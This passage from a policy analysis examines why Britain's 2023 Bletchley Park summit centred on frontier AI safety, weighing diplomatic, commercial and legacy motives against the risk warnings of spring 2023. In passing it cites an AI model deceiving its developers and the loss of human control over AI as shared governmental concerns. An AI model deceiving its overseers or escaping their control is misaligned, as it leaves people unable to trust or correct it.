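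President Biden's executive order, signed two days before the summit, would require developers to give the American government the results of their safety tests, while Britain still relied on voluntary access. In a speech at the American embassy on the day the summit opened, Vice President Harris said that safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", which included wrongful imprisonment through biased facial recognition as well as AI-designed bioweapons (Harris, 2023). A background note for reporters lists defining AI safety in this way among the speech's main goals (American Presidency Project, 2023), so she was deliberately offering a broader definition than Britain's.

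Harris also announced an American AI Safety Institute, less than a week after Sunak had promised that Britain would set up the world's first. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, repeated the announcement at Bletchley. According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2023), the American institute would work on dangerous capabilities, but also on discrimination and marking AI-generated content. Harris said that American policies should be "a model for global policy". Raimondo told the summit that countries had to cooperate on global problems but that "we will compete as nations".

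Anand Menon, director of the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg that the United States "definitely cut across the summit" and called the timing of its announcement insensitive. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* described the announcement as "stealing Britain's thunder". A British official replied that Washington had disclosed its plan for an institute months before and had meant the announcement to coincide with the summit. The White House could have coordinated with London and still wanted the attention for itself.

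This was rivalry over who would lead, and it does not show that Washington objected to China's presence. China Daily's *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023) claimed that Washington did object and that Britain was therefore sidelining China, but the newspaper is owned by the Chinese state and the article gave no source. Raimondo shared a stage with Wu, and their governments joined the same declaration.

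The Americans seem to have accepted a meeting with China, but not to have needed Britain to arrange one. The White House wanted to write rules for AI "with allies and partners" that reflected democratic values. It also announced that 30 countries, including Britain but not China, had joined its declaration on military AI. Drexel told *TIME* that the chip controls amounted to "something close to economic war on China", and that people would be wrong to conclude from Bletchley that the two powers were coming together. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, was more hopeful, pointing out that Washington and Moscow had agreed in 1968 to limit the spread of nuclear weapons although they were enemies.

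Trager's example supports cooperation between rivals, but it doesn't show that they need a third country to bring it about. Horsfall writes in *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat* that Xi himself travelled to the United States within weeks of the summit, his first visit in six years.

### The agenda a bridge would need

A host trying to bring America and China together needs a subject that neither government will refuse to discuss, and severe risk from frontier AI is a strong candidate. Singer argues that no government wants terrorists to build biological weapons with AI, or a model in its own infrastructure to deceive its developers, whichever country made it. Other subjects would have divided the guests. China requires AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values", so a session on misinformation or free expression could have become a quarrel, and talks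 on chips would have been even more divisive. Frontier safety also had supporters in China. Prominent Chinese academics had signed the extinction statement, and in October the computer scientist Andrew Yao joined other Chinese and Western researchers in calling for tighter regulation of advanced AI. Drexel suspected that the Chinese researchers had cleared the call with officials first.

The United States and China also had possible common ground beyond severe risk. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, pointed out that China and the other 192 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, had adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. The United States was not a member at the time, which weakens the example, but both countries accepted the passages on fairness, privacy and bias in the Bletchley declaration. US Vice President Kamala Harris wanted these issues on the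 agenda.

If asked, China would have said it wanted access to technology and a greater say for poorer countries. Cuéllar recalls that delegates disagreed about how broad the agenda should be, and that some focused on technology transfer and on ensuring that developing countries shared in the benefits. Britain could have offered a summit on AI for development, with safety as one session, and China would probably have liked that better. The United States might have been harder to please, since it was restricting access to the most important technology. To act as a bridge, Britain would therefore have had to choose between a subject that China preferred and one that both governments could tolerate.

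On balance, a wish to be a bridge between the United States and China would make a frontier-safety agenda more likely than a wish for a convening role, business or a legacy would. If Britain had cared only about bringing the two powers together, the chance of this agenda might have been about one half with scientists' warnings and one in five without them. Both figures are judgements, and the second is lower because few officials in Washington or Beijing would have seen severe risk as common ground without the warnings.

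### Whether the subject or the guest came first

If Britain chose the summit's agenda in order to act as a bridge, it must have wanted to include China before it chose the subject. This is a hoop test, and it can be checked against the order of public statements.

| Date in 2023 | What Britain said about the subject | Where China stood |
|---|---|---|
| 7–8 June | The risks of AI, "including frontier systems" | Downing Street speaks only of like-minded countries |
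| 10 August | A summit on AI safety | Invitation undecided |
| 4 September | Objectives centred on frontier AI | Invitation not yet confirmed |
| 19 September | No change | Cleverly confirms the invitation |
| 25 September | Misuse and loss of control | Invited, on terms still under discussion |

Britain set the summit's theme of safety more than three months before it confirmed China's invitation. In a September preview of the summit, the legal scholar Anu Bradford (2023) called the choice between inviting China and holding a more exclusive gathering the biggest decision still facing British officials.

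In June, Sunak may already have wanted China at the summit but spoken only of like-minded countries while he tried to persuade the Americans. If so, the chance that he would have spoken this way at both the announcement and the committee hearing was perhaps 0.3. If he had no such plan, the chance was about 0.9. On these figures, his words were three times as likely if he had no early bridge motive, which is just under five decibels of evidence against one on Fairfield and Charman's scale. That is moderate evidence, and a Downing Street paper from May proposing to bring Washington and Beijing together would easily outweigh it.

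It is less clear whether China's invitation influenced the narrowing of the agenda in September. Officials were probably discussing the invitation while they drafted the objectives, and the scope paper came six days after Cleverly's statement. They may have left out misinformation partly to avoid a dispute with China. But they also left out bias and job losses, which Beijing had no obvious reason to refuse to discuss.

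Ministers argued that the danger of frontier AI made China's presence necessary. The dates fit this explanation better than the reverse, that a wish to include China led Britain to choose AI safety as the subject. They do not fit perfectly, because Sunak was already taking existential risk seriously when he told MPs that he was planning a meeting of like-minded countries, so his concern did not immediately lead him to invite China. Most likely, the subject came first, people inside and outside government then argued that a safety agreement without China would be worth little, and Cleverly's efforts to repair relations made an invitation easier. Hopes of acting as a bridge may have helped to win that argument over the summer, but they probably did little to determine the summit's subject.

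### What came of the bridge

After the summit, Sunak said that some people had opposed inviting China and others had thought it would never agree to anything, and that "both were wrong". China did sign the Bletchley Declaration, but the agreement did not lead to regular three-way diplomacy. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration, and China was not among them. Most of the ten were American allies, so the group was more like the one Sunak had gathered on the second day at Bletchley than the one on the first.

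China's interest in AI safety grew. By October 2024, Singer wrote, Chinese leaders were repeatedly praising Bletchley, and the premier, Li Qiang, and the foreign minister, Wang Yi, had called for measures to prevent loss of human control over AI. The Communist Party had decided that year that China needed a system for overseeing AI safety. Bletchley may have encouraged this interest, but Chinese scientists were already worried, and models everywhere were becoming more capable.

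Britain kept talking to China about AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records a meeting between British and Chinese officials in May 2025, under Britain's Labour government. It names no American participants. Meanwhile, the United States and China have dealt with each other directly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing*, written by Americans who had just visited Chinese experts, notes that AI was on the agenda for a US-China summit in Beijing during Donald Trump's second term. Britain did not take part in that summit.

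## Safety as the best subject for a self-interested host

None of Britain's four motives alone made a summit confined to frontier safety more likely than not. But Sunak's government had all four at once, and frontier safety served each at least tolerably, so it could be the best choice overall without being the best for any one of them. A summit on ethics would have suited Britain's wish to convene other countries but would have given Sunak a dull legacy. An investment fair would have pleased London's technology companies but given the United States and China nothing to agree on.

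The national-interest explanation is strongest when it combines the motives with the conditions of 2023:

1. The government wanted a summit that leaders would attend, that AI companies would welcome, that people would remember Sunak for, and that both the United States and China could join.
2. Other governments and international bodies had already taken the familiar AI subjects, and nobody had taken frontier safety.
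3. Britain had the right assets for frontier safety: DeepMind, its security agencies, academic centres that studied AI risk, and access to the heads of the leading companies.
4. The subject cost little at home, because it bound few British firms and needed no new law.
5. A government chooses the subject that serves its interests best at the lowest cost.

If all of this is true, ministers would have chosen frontier safety even if they had not feared AI. Britain plausibly had the four motives, and most arguments from self-interest assume that governments weigh advantages against disadvantages. The claims about the crowded field, Britain's assets and the disadvantages at home are more doubtful.

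### The crowded field

By the summer of 2023 many governments were writing rules for AI. British officials had sat on the working groups behind the OECD's AI Principles of May 2019, Ritchie and colleagues write, which call for AI to be fair, transparent, safe and accountable. The European Union was negotiating its AI Act. The Council of Europe was drafting the first treaty on AI, which concerned human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Rachovitsa writes that Britain drew on the Alan Turing Institute, its national centre for AI research, for that work. The G7, led by Japan, was preparing a code of conduct for developers. When Britain announced its summit in June, some critics complained that it was adding to "an already crowded landscape", according to Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023).

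British officials explained their choice of subject by pointing to the international work already under way on AI. Two weeks before the summit, Jonathan Berry, the minister for AI, said in UKTN's *Conservative AI boss on safety summit aims and risk of snubbing China* (2023) that many international bodies were working on other aspects of AI safety and that Britain should not add needlessly to "an already crowded space". Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, said that Sunak chose existential risk to avoid duplicating work in the G7 and elsewhere, ITPro Today reported. White's statement is the most direct official support for the argument because it attributes the reasoning to the prime minister himself.

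Officials knew what the other forums were doing. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) is the transcript of a Commons hearing held six days after the summit. Emran Mian, a senior official in the technology department, told MPs that the same civil servants and ministers had worked on both the G7 process and the summit. He thought that Britain's existing regulators could handle most harms from the use of AI, and that "the gap has been on the safety side".

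But others had already done more on frontier safety than this suggests. In June 2023 the European Parliament added general-purpose AI systems to its draft of the AI Act, and before the summit seven leading developers made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. The UN's advisory body on AI came too late to have much influence on the choice of subject, since Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, still called it "recently announced" on 8 November. By then Martha Bennett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, could argue in ITPro that the EU's law, Biden's order and the G7's code all had more substance than the Bletchley Declaration.

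The other subjects were also only partly taken. The OECD and the Council of Europe worked mainly through officials who drafted texts, which left much more room for a government that wanted to host a summit than for people who wanted to write rules. Britain could probably have been the first country to gather national leaders and the heads of AI companies for a summit on bias, jobs or elections.

### Britain's assets

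The Lowy Institute's *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit* dismissed the summit as good optics with little substance, but credited Britain with a "top-tier position in frontier AI research". The head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, sat on the Taskforce's advisory board. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk pointed out that ministers' March white paper had cited its researchers' work on malicious uses of AI. The white paper also cited a paper on how governments should monitor AI, by a former member of the centre and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In October, Sunak said that AI companies had trusted Britain, "uniquely in the world", with privileged access to their models.

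That access was more limited than it sounded. Clifford told MPs that Britain was still negotiating the detailed agreements with the first three companies. Britain had not asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The wider testing plan was not binding, so in theory the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

Britain also acquired much of its expertise after choosing the subject. The Taskforce hired researchers from universities and companies over the summer, and Mian said that officials had worried about attracting the right people and were "pleasantly surprised" by those who came. They would have had less to worry about if ministers had picked frontier safety because Britain could already staff it. Britain has since benefited from the investment, though Sunak could not have counted on this in 2023. CEPA, a Washington think tank, wrote in 2026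 that Britain's institute was the only non-American body with access to Anthropic's Mythos model to judge its safety.

Britain's assets also suited other subjects. In 2018 the Lords committee had based its case for ethics on Britain's "particular blend of national assets" (quoted in Low, 2018). Ministers could have matched some national strength to almost any AI subject, so Britain's assets made frontier safety a possible choice but not the obvious one.

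### The cost at home and the Royal Society speech

Sunak's speech at the Royal Society on 26 October is the best evidence that Britain could take up frontier safety with little sacrifice. He began by saying that "the easy speech", which in his heart he wanted to give, would be about AI's opportunities, but that the right one was about its dangers. He said AI could make it easier to build chemical and biological weapons, and criminals could use it for cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In the most extreme and unlikely cases, he said, humanity could "lose control of AI completely". The government published an assessment by the intelligence services the same day.

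After describing these dangers, Sunak told people not to lose sleep over loss of control and said Britain would "always have a presumption" in favour of innovation. He offered a testing institute, a summit and an expert panel, none of which placed a legal duty on any company. In the last third of the speech he advertised Britain's visas, computing power and low taxes, and praised two British AI start-ups by name.

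Asked afterwards about regulation, Sunak said that encouraging innovation had "historically" been the right approach and that it was hard to regulate something without fully understanding it, according to City AM's *Rishi Sunak*. In Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called this view of AI "overly bleak" and said that it ignored years of research into the technology's social and ethical risks. Dragos Tudorache, who was helping to lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, told reporters that it made no sense to see a substantial risk and then "do nothing about it".

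Tudorache was unfair, because the government had promised to keep funding its new institute at the same level until the end of the decade. But he had identified why the subject might attract a self-interested host. Sunak could warn of a catastrophe without having to pass a law. Suppose the chance of a grave warning with no new law was 0.9 if ministers were only pursuing advantage, and 0.5 if they were frightened, since frightened ministers might either legislate or build up expertise first. The speech would then be about two and a half decibels of evidence for advantage, too little to settle much. Ministers had rejected new laws in their March white paper, so their reluctance to regulate came before the choice of subject and may have had little to do with it.

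The summit threatened few British firms. Clifford told MPs that the companies able to train the largest models were all based in the United States, London or China, and that the burden of testing fell on "seven very large corporations". He said smaller firms that built products on those models could "go to the races".

A summit on existing harms might have embarrassed the government more. Greg Clark, the committee's chairman, spent much of the hearing on these harms. He read out draft American rules on the use of AI in policing, immigration and the screening of tenants. He also said that Britain's voluntary standard for disclosing the algorithms used in public services had produced only six reports in more than a year. When he asked whether the Electoral Commission had the powers to deal with deepfakes, Mian had no answer ready. If Britain had invited other countries to discuss bias or elections,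 their delegations could have asked the same questions.

Focusing on frontier safety still drew political complaints from two sides, which a summit on AI in hospitals would have avoided. The committee had recommended a narrow AI bill, and Tracey Crouch, one of its members, complained that the King's Speech the day before the hearing had left it out. She had found some witnesses' accounts of AI's potential harms "quite frightening", and the government's plans did not reassure her. The free-market Institute of Economic Affairs' *AI overregulation risks human progress* (2023) made the opposite complaint, warning that "fear mongering" might destroy a young industry.

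### The charge that the focus served business

ITPro Today reported that many researchers and campaigners saw Sunak's position as an attempt to court technology companies while the economy was weak. They feared that talk of superintelligence would distract politicians from laws on existing problems. In *Bletchley Park AI Summit* (2023), the French foreign-policy institute IRIS argued that the largest companies would rather see governments regulate an apocalyptic future than examine their present models, and that Britain wanted those companies' European investment. The AI Now Institute later wrote that concerns about existential risk had often drawn attention away from enforcing existing laws.

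IRIS also suspected that the companies wanted licensing rules to hold back smaller rivals, especially open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use. Ciaran Martin, writing for the Blavatnik School of Government, had a similar worry about "regulatory capture", in which established firms benefit from rules that keep competitors out. But Britain introduced no licences, and it invited Mistral, a French open-source company, to the meeting on testing. Clifford rejected the charge of capture, arguing that the companies under unusual scrutiny were those building unusually powerful models. The complaint that the summit distracted from existing harms is therefore more convincing than the complaint that it shut out competitors.

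Even so, the industry disagreed about the subject. Demis Hassabis supported Sunak's focus, saying that nobody should wait until "the eve of AGI", or human-level AI, to discuss its risks. Meta sent its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, who according to Martin argued at Bletchley that the dangers were fairly mild.

Clifford recalled that people often asked him why, as an entrepreneur and investor, he was emphasising safety instead of innovation. They evidently thought a country that wanted business would emphasise innovation. Clifford replied that people would adopt AI only if it was safe. Just before the summit he wrote, in the PoliticsHome article *Britain can become a leader in AI safety*, that British leadership on safety was "already attracting" talent and investment from top AI companies. He gave no examples, and he was promoting the summit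 at the time.

The focus on safety suited OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic best, because their leaders were already talking about catastrophic risk. They had raised that risk with Sunak in May. If Britain chose the subject to please them, it did so partly because of their warnings about AI.

### When ministers made the argument

Some versions of the argument from opportunity date from well after the summit. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes Bletchley's focus on extreme risks as a complement to broader work at the UN, the OECD and the G20. A writer who knows how the summit turned out can easily find reasons for its choice of subject.

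But ministers made much the same argument before the summit. In September 2023 the UK government listed the bodies already working on AI and said the summit would build on their efforts. Later that month the government left other subjects to those bodies in the scope paper, and Berry and White defended that choice in October.

All of these statements came after the June announcement, when Sunak had already chosen safety as the theme. Blair and Hague, who were themselves worried about loss of control, made the closest outside case for British leadership on safe AI six days after the announcement. They wanted their proposed laboratory, Sentinel, to become the "brain" of both a British and an international regulator. A member of Blair's institute explained the plan in *Tony Blair Institute AI safety work*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, many of whom worry that AI could cause a catastrophe.

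The dates suggest that the crowded field helped ministers narrow the agenda in September, or at least defend the narrower version, but they do not show that it led Sunak to choose safety in June.

### Other subjects that fit the same premises

If the argument from opportunity would have justified almost any subject, it does little to explain why Britain chose safety. The table compares five possible summits using the same tests. Its entries are judgements about how each subject would have looked to a British minister in mid-2023.

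| Subject | Competition from other bodies | British assets | Likely cost at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and bias | Heavy | Universities, law firms, the BBC | Questions about Britain's own weak transparency rules |
| Elections | Moderate | The BBC, online safety legislation | Questions about deepfakes before a general election |
| Jobs | Moderate | Few that other countries lacked | Anxiety among voters |
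| Medicine | Moderate | DeepMind, the National Health Service | Very low |
| Frontier safety | Light but growing | DeepMind, GCHQ, academic centres, access to companies | Calls for laws that Sunak did not want |

The argument does count against ethics and jobs as subjects. Elections are harder to dismiss, because several large countries were due to vote in 2024 and ministers put election disruption on the programme for the first day. Medicine was a stronger candidate still, because Britain had assets in the field and a summit on it carried little risk of upsetting anyone. On the morning of his speech, Sunak visited Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, where researchers were building a model to predict heart attacks and strokes from a picture of the eye. He also announced £100 million for the use of AI in treating diseases.

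Parliament also had a broader agenda ready. In August the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had published a list of 12 challenges that AI posed for governments. When the summit closed, Clark asked for the more immediate challenges to be treated as urgently as frontier risks.

Frontier safety was a better subject than medicine for attracting powerful people quickly. Few presidents or vice-presidents would have crossed the Atlantic to discuss eye scans, and the United States and China did not need a new forum for hospital software. By the summer of 2023, however, scientists and company heads had warned of catastrophe, and many leaders felt they had to respond. The alarm these warnings created was frontier safety's main advantage over its closest competitors.

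### The warnings behind the opportunity

The main objection to this argument is that the opening Britain supposedly exploited existed because scientists and companies had made severe risk a public subject, so the national-interest explanation depends on a cause that belongs to the safety-concern explanation. Tudorache told reporters that Sunak began to sound the alarm in earnest only after the open letter of March 2023, and that until then everyone in Britain had been "asleep at the wheel". Tudorache was defending a rival approach to AI, but Sunak himself cited the developers' warnings as a reason to act.

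The objection also applies to Britain's assets. Cambridge had a centre for existential risk because its founders took such risks seriously. Mian thought experts joined the Taskforce because they knew the issue was significant. If nobody had feared advanced AI, Britain would still have had DeepMind and GCHQ, but few specialists in frontier safety and no obvious reason to ask companies for early access to their models.

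A defender can reply that ideas are always available and that governments choose among them. Stephen Hawking warned in 2014 that full AI could end the human race, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book on the danger the same year. British governments held no summit on it for nine years. When Sunak held one, he was also hearing warnings about jobs, bias and fake images. On this view, he chose among all these subjects according to British interests.

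The reply is correct that warnings alone were not enough. But national interest was still only a contributing cause, not a sufficient one, because a government can only choose from the ideas it has, and the warnings of 2023 were far more useful to a host than Hawking's. They came from company heads whose products were in the news and who were willing to attend.

Clifford gave MPs a reason for the summit that depended less on public alarm. OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million training GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, and he expected companies to invest 10 to 100 times as much in the models of 2024. Nobody, including the developers, could say in advance what those models would be able to do. An official could have concluded from the spending figures, without reading any open letter, that a summit was needed, but would then have been acting from concern about safety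 rather than national interest.

If scientists and companies had issued their warnings but ministers had not believed them, the four motives together might have had a 0.4 chance of producing a frontier-safety agenda. That is higher than the estimates for business or legacy alone, because frontier safety was an acceptable compromise, but lower than the estimate for the bridge motive alone, because the wishes for business and for a well-attended summit both favoured a broader subject. Anyone who doubts that elections or medicine could have attracted the same guests might reasonably put the figure above 0.5. If nobody had issued the warnings, the chance would have been about 0.1, because although frontier safety would still have had few rivals and needed no new law, hardly anyone would have come to discuss it.

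## What changed between March and June 2023

Government policy changed a great deal in the spring of 2023, though Britain's four motives stayed much the same. In late March ministers published a white paper that put growth first. By mid-June they had announced a global summit on AI safety and redirected a £100 million programme for AI adoption towards research into AI's dangers.

Steady motives alone cannot explain a sudden change. Scientists, company heads and officials warned of severe risks that spring, which may have caused the change. Another possible cause is the success of ChatGPT, which made AI a more rewarding subject for any politician, including one who never worried about catastrophe.

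### The pause letter and the April Taskforce

In late March the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking developers to stop training models larger than OpenAI's new GPT-4 for six months. Elon Musk signed it, as did several people with influence in Britain. Ritchie and colleagues list the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and the technology investor Ian Hogarth. The letter also called for new regulators, certification of AI systems and rules on liability for harm. The Conservative MP Damian Collins cited the letter in the Commons when arguing that companies should have to show that their systems were safe.

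In April Hogarth wrote an essay for the *Financial Times* about the race between companies to build artificial general intelligence. He argued that governments might need to regulate it and wrote that "we are not powerless to slow down this race".

Ministers were still talking mainly about growth. In the UK Government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, published on 24 April, Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, promised "sovereign capabilities and broad adoption" of foundation models. They had first mentioned the Taskforce in March, in a review of foreign and defence policy. They planned to spend the money on AI infrastructure and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots within six months. They also cited research suggesting that wide adoption could triple national productivity growth.

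The April announcement did mention safety. Ministers wanted Britain to be "a global standard bearer for AI safety", and Donelan called safety and reliability the greatest capability the country could develop, arguing that businesses and the public would not adopt a technology they did not trust. The next day, *UK Government announces £100 million in funding for Foundation Model Taskforce* (Pieters, 2023), a post on a forum for effective altruists, concluded that the main motive seemed to be faster economic growth. Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, had good reason to notice if the government shared their worries about AI.

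### Warnings inside and outside the government

Some people in government had been worried for longer. James Phillips, a former science adviser in Downing Street, recalls in The Spectator's *Mind games* that he and his colleagues grew "increasingly concerned" by what researchers at technology companies told them. Some researchers thought superintelligent AI was much closer than the public knew, and some were frightened by systems they could not understand or predict. Phillips heard these concerns before 2023, but no summit followed at that time.

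On 13 May 2023 Russell complained that ministers still favoured a light touch even though civil servants had warned them of an existential threat, according to LBC's *AI pioneer warns Government offering little defence against threat of technology* (2023). If he was right, officials' private warnings alone had not been enough to change policy by then.

Five days later Sunak promised "guardrails" for AI. LBC's *‘Guardrails’ will be put in place to regulate growth of AI* (2023) mentions threats to jobs and the spread of disinformation, and notes that BT, the telecoms company, had just announced plans to cut up to 55,000 jobs, partly because of AI. The summit would later leave these familiar harms to other forums. Hayward (2023), in *Is the government’s approach to AI hardening?*, wrote that officials had begun briefing journalists about a tougher approach while some scientists gave apocalyptic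 warnings and "people panicked about ChatGPT". Both pressures were growing at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

### The Downing Street meeting of 24 May

On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. According to their joint statement that day, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (UK Government, 2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Sunak said Britain was well placed to lead international talks on safeguards, and the company heads agreed to work with the Taskforce. The statement does not mention a summit.

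Later accounts differ about who raised what. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), which relies on two unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting, describes a polite discussion of AI's benefits for the British economy until Sunak surprised his visitors by asking about the risks. He then invited them to the summit and got each to agree to let the government test new models before release. Ritchie and colleagues, drawing on a history that Politico published in December 2024, write that the company heads argued that Britain could lead an international summit.

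By Sunak's account, the companies warned him about AI and the summit was his own idea. On Tools and Weapons in May 2026, he said the three men had come to tell him that AI was improving faster than they had expected and that political leaders needed to prepare for the risks. He said he thought about this overnight and told his staff the next day that world leaders should have a dedicated forum for AI. He gave the New York Times a similar account that month, saying that "the pace of development was surprising even to them," in an article that also appeared as The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The article traces AISI to the meeting but does not identify who suggested a summit.

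Sunak now advises Anthropic, and his account of its chief executive coming to warn the government makes the company look responsible. TIME's sources may have worked for Sunak, who looks more perceptive if he raised the risks himself. The two accounts are partly compatible, since the visitors could have described the pace of progress before Sunak pressed them on the danger. Matt Clifford supported one part of Sunak's account in November 2023, when he told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the prime minister had observed that summer that AI systems already had capabilities that "surprised their creators".

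Sunak was discussing existential threats with the company heads two weeks before he announced the summit. If they didn't bring the concern to him, he had already picked it up from someone else.

The origin of the summit itself is less certain. TIME reports that Sunak invited his visitors to an event the government was already planning, while Sunak remembers having the idea after meeting them. If TIME is right, the meeting did not prompt the summit, though the pause letter and the civil servants' warnings came early enough to have done so. TIME's account, written 20 months later, may also describe an early suggestion as a plan.

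### Sunak's question about the extinction statement

TIME's account of the meeting appears to get the order of events wrong. Its sources say Sunak asked the company heads why they had signed a "worrying declaration" that AI was as risky as pandemics or nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, an American research group, published that statement on 30 May, six days after the meeting. TIME cannot mean a later meeting, because it puts Sunak's London Tech Week speech of 12 June about three weeks afterwards. The description also doesn't fit the pause letter, which called for a halt to training and which none of the three company heads signed.

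The simplest explanation is that Sunak knew about the statement before the public did. Hundreds of people had signed it by 30 May, so the organisers must have circulated it in advance. The company heads could have signed before they came to Downing Street, and they or an adviser could have told Sunak. TIME's sources may also have confused two conversations, since they were recalling events from more than a year earlier. But the dates can be explained without assuming a mistake, and the joint statement confirms that existential threats came up that day.

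### The announcement and the June Taskforce

All three company heads signed the extinction statement, along with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had just left Google to speak freely about AI's risks. Sunak announced the summit eight days after the statement came out.

In its announcement, the UK government cited the experts' warning and said that the G7 leaders, who had met in Hiroshima in May, all wanted a shared approach to AI. It also reported that the American data company Palantir would make Britain its European headquarters for AI development.

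On 18 June the government appointed Ian Hogarth to chair the Foundation Model Taskforce and gave it a new main task, safety research in preparation for the summit (UK Government, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*). The first progress report from the renamed Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), which Hogarth wrote in September, concentrated on risk.

| | 24 April | 18 June | 7 September |
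|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | "Sovereign capabilities and broad adoption" | To "lead vital AI safety research" | To "evaluate risk at the frontier of AI" |
| Planned work | Infrastructure, and AI pilots in public services | Research on risks, and advice on international safety standards | Tests of whether models increase dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats |
| Leadership | Clifford advises while ministers look for a chair | Hogarth | Hogarth, with an advisory board of AI researchers and security officials |

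Between April and June, the Taskforce kept its £100 million in funding, was still modelled on Britain's Covid vaccine taskforce, and still reported directly to the prime minister, but its emphasis changed. In April, ministers had presented safety as a way to encourage adoption of AI. By June, safety was the Taskforce's main work, though ministers still promised growth and better public services.

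Ministers changed the Taskforce's purpose before they had the staff for it. When Hogarth arrived in June, the technology department employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar. Rajkumar had paused his doctorate to join in April, and Hogarth wrote that he had "materially influenced" many of Britain's efforts on frontier safety, so at least one specialist was advising the department before the May meeting. By September the Taskforce's researchers had more than 50 years of frontier AI experience between them.

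The choice of Hogarth also suggests that Sunak wanted to do more than attract AI companies. Ministers praised Hogarth's commercial experience, but he had also publicly criticised the race to build more powerful AI and signed the pause letter, which had just asked companies to stop training their largest models. Sunak could easily have found an investor who had not signed it. Hogarth had been an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest. The Star reports that the company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and might soon be worth $900 billion. Selling the stake is good evidence of Hogarth's own conviction, but not of Sunak's.

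### Advisers and effective altruists

Clifford helped design the Taskforce in the spring of 2023, according to a profile in TIME. He was an entrepreneur on first-name terms with the leaders of the main AI companies, and he thought governments had established ways of talking to each other but none for talking to OpenAI or Anthropic. He was already advising ministers in April, when the Taskforce was mainly about adoption, so his presence alone cannot explain the change of purpose. His advice may, however, have changed with the evidence.

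Henry de Zoete, who now runs AISI, was Sunak's adviser in 2023 and 2024. His official biography, the UK Government's *Henry De Zoete*, credits him with leading Britain's AI strategy in that role, including the creation of AISI and the summit. It does not give the month he started, so it is unclear whether he helped Sunak decide to hold the summit or only helped organise it. Trendall (2026), in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*, describes his earlier work for the Conservative minister Michael Gove and as digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign for Brexit. He had an obvious reason to want Britain to succeed outside the European Union. An adviser can want national prestige and also worry about AI, and Sunak may have done both.

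Some critics thought effective altruists had steered the government towards extreme risks. As evidence, Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, an investigation by the journalistic non-profit The Citizens, reports that Paul Christiano, a member of the Taskforce's advisory board, had advised Open Philanthropy, a large funder connected to the movement. It also reports that David Krueger, a researcher who helped to plan the Taskforce's work, had received about $2.3 million from effective-altruist organisations. The article describes commercial ties too, including Hassabis's investments in Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First.

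Most of this evidence concerns people whose roles the Taskforce announced on 7 September, three months after Sunak announced the summit. They may have influenced the Taskforce's research, and perhaps the scope paper later that month, but the investigation does not show that they had any part in the June decision. A grant or a former job shows a connection, but not what advice these people gave or what ministers did with it.

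Effective altruists may have had more influence through the warnings about AI. According to Byline Times, the movement's funding is "all over" frontier AI and research on its risks. If that money helped produce the arguments that reached Sunak in May, the movement was one source of the concern, which would support the explanation that the summit was motivated by safety.

### Whether ChatGPT was enough

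A defender of the national-interest explanation can accept this sequence and still deny that concern about risk was a separate cause. ChatGPT had attracted 100 million monthly users by early 2023, and G7 leaders were discussing AI by May. On this reading, Britain's interests changed that spring because AI had become a way for the government to gain the influence, investment and legacy it already wanted.

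ChatGPT raised the value of a summit, but it came out in November 2022, and by April ministers had already responded with the first version of the Taskforce. They wanted Britain to use models like ChatGPT and build some of its own. Two more months of public enthusiasm would better explain a larger budget or an earlier summit than the programme's turn towards safety research.

Suppose there was a 0.5 chance that ministers would change the Taskforce's purpose in this way by June if warnings about severe risk influenced them, and a 0.1 chance if only ChatGPT's popularity did. The change would then be five times as likely if the warnings had influence, which is about seven decibels of evidence that they did on Fairfield and Charman's scale. Both probabilities are judgements, and a reader who thinks governments often rewrite the aims of new programmes would put the second one higher, which would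 weaken the evidence.

Sunak might also have seen the warnings only as publicity and chosen a topical theme without believing in it. The new Taskforce is equally consistent with this account and with sincere concern, because an opportunist would also have wanted his programme to match his summit.

Sunak's question on 24 May is better evidence against pure opportunism. If he did ask the company heads about a statement that the public had not yet seen, its publicity cannot have first drawn his interest. He might have foreseen the headlines, and the story depends on two people's memories, but it suggests that he took the warning seriously before doing so could help him with voters.

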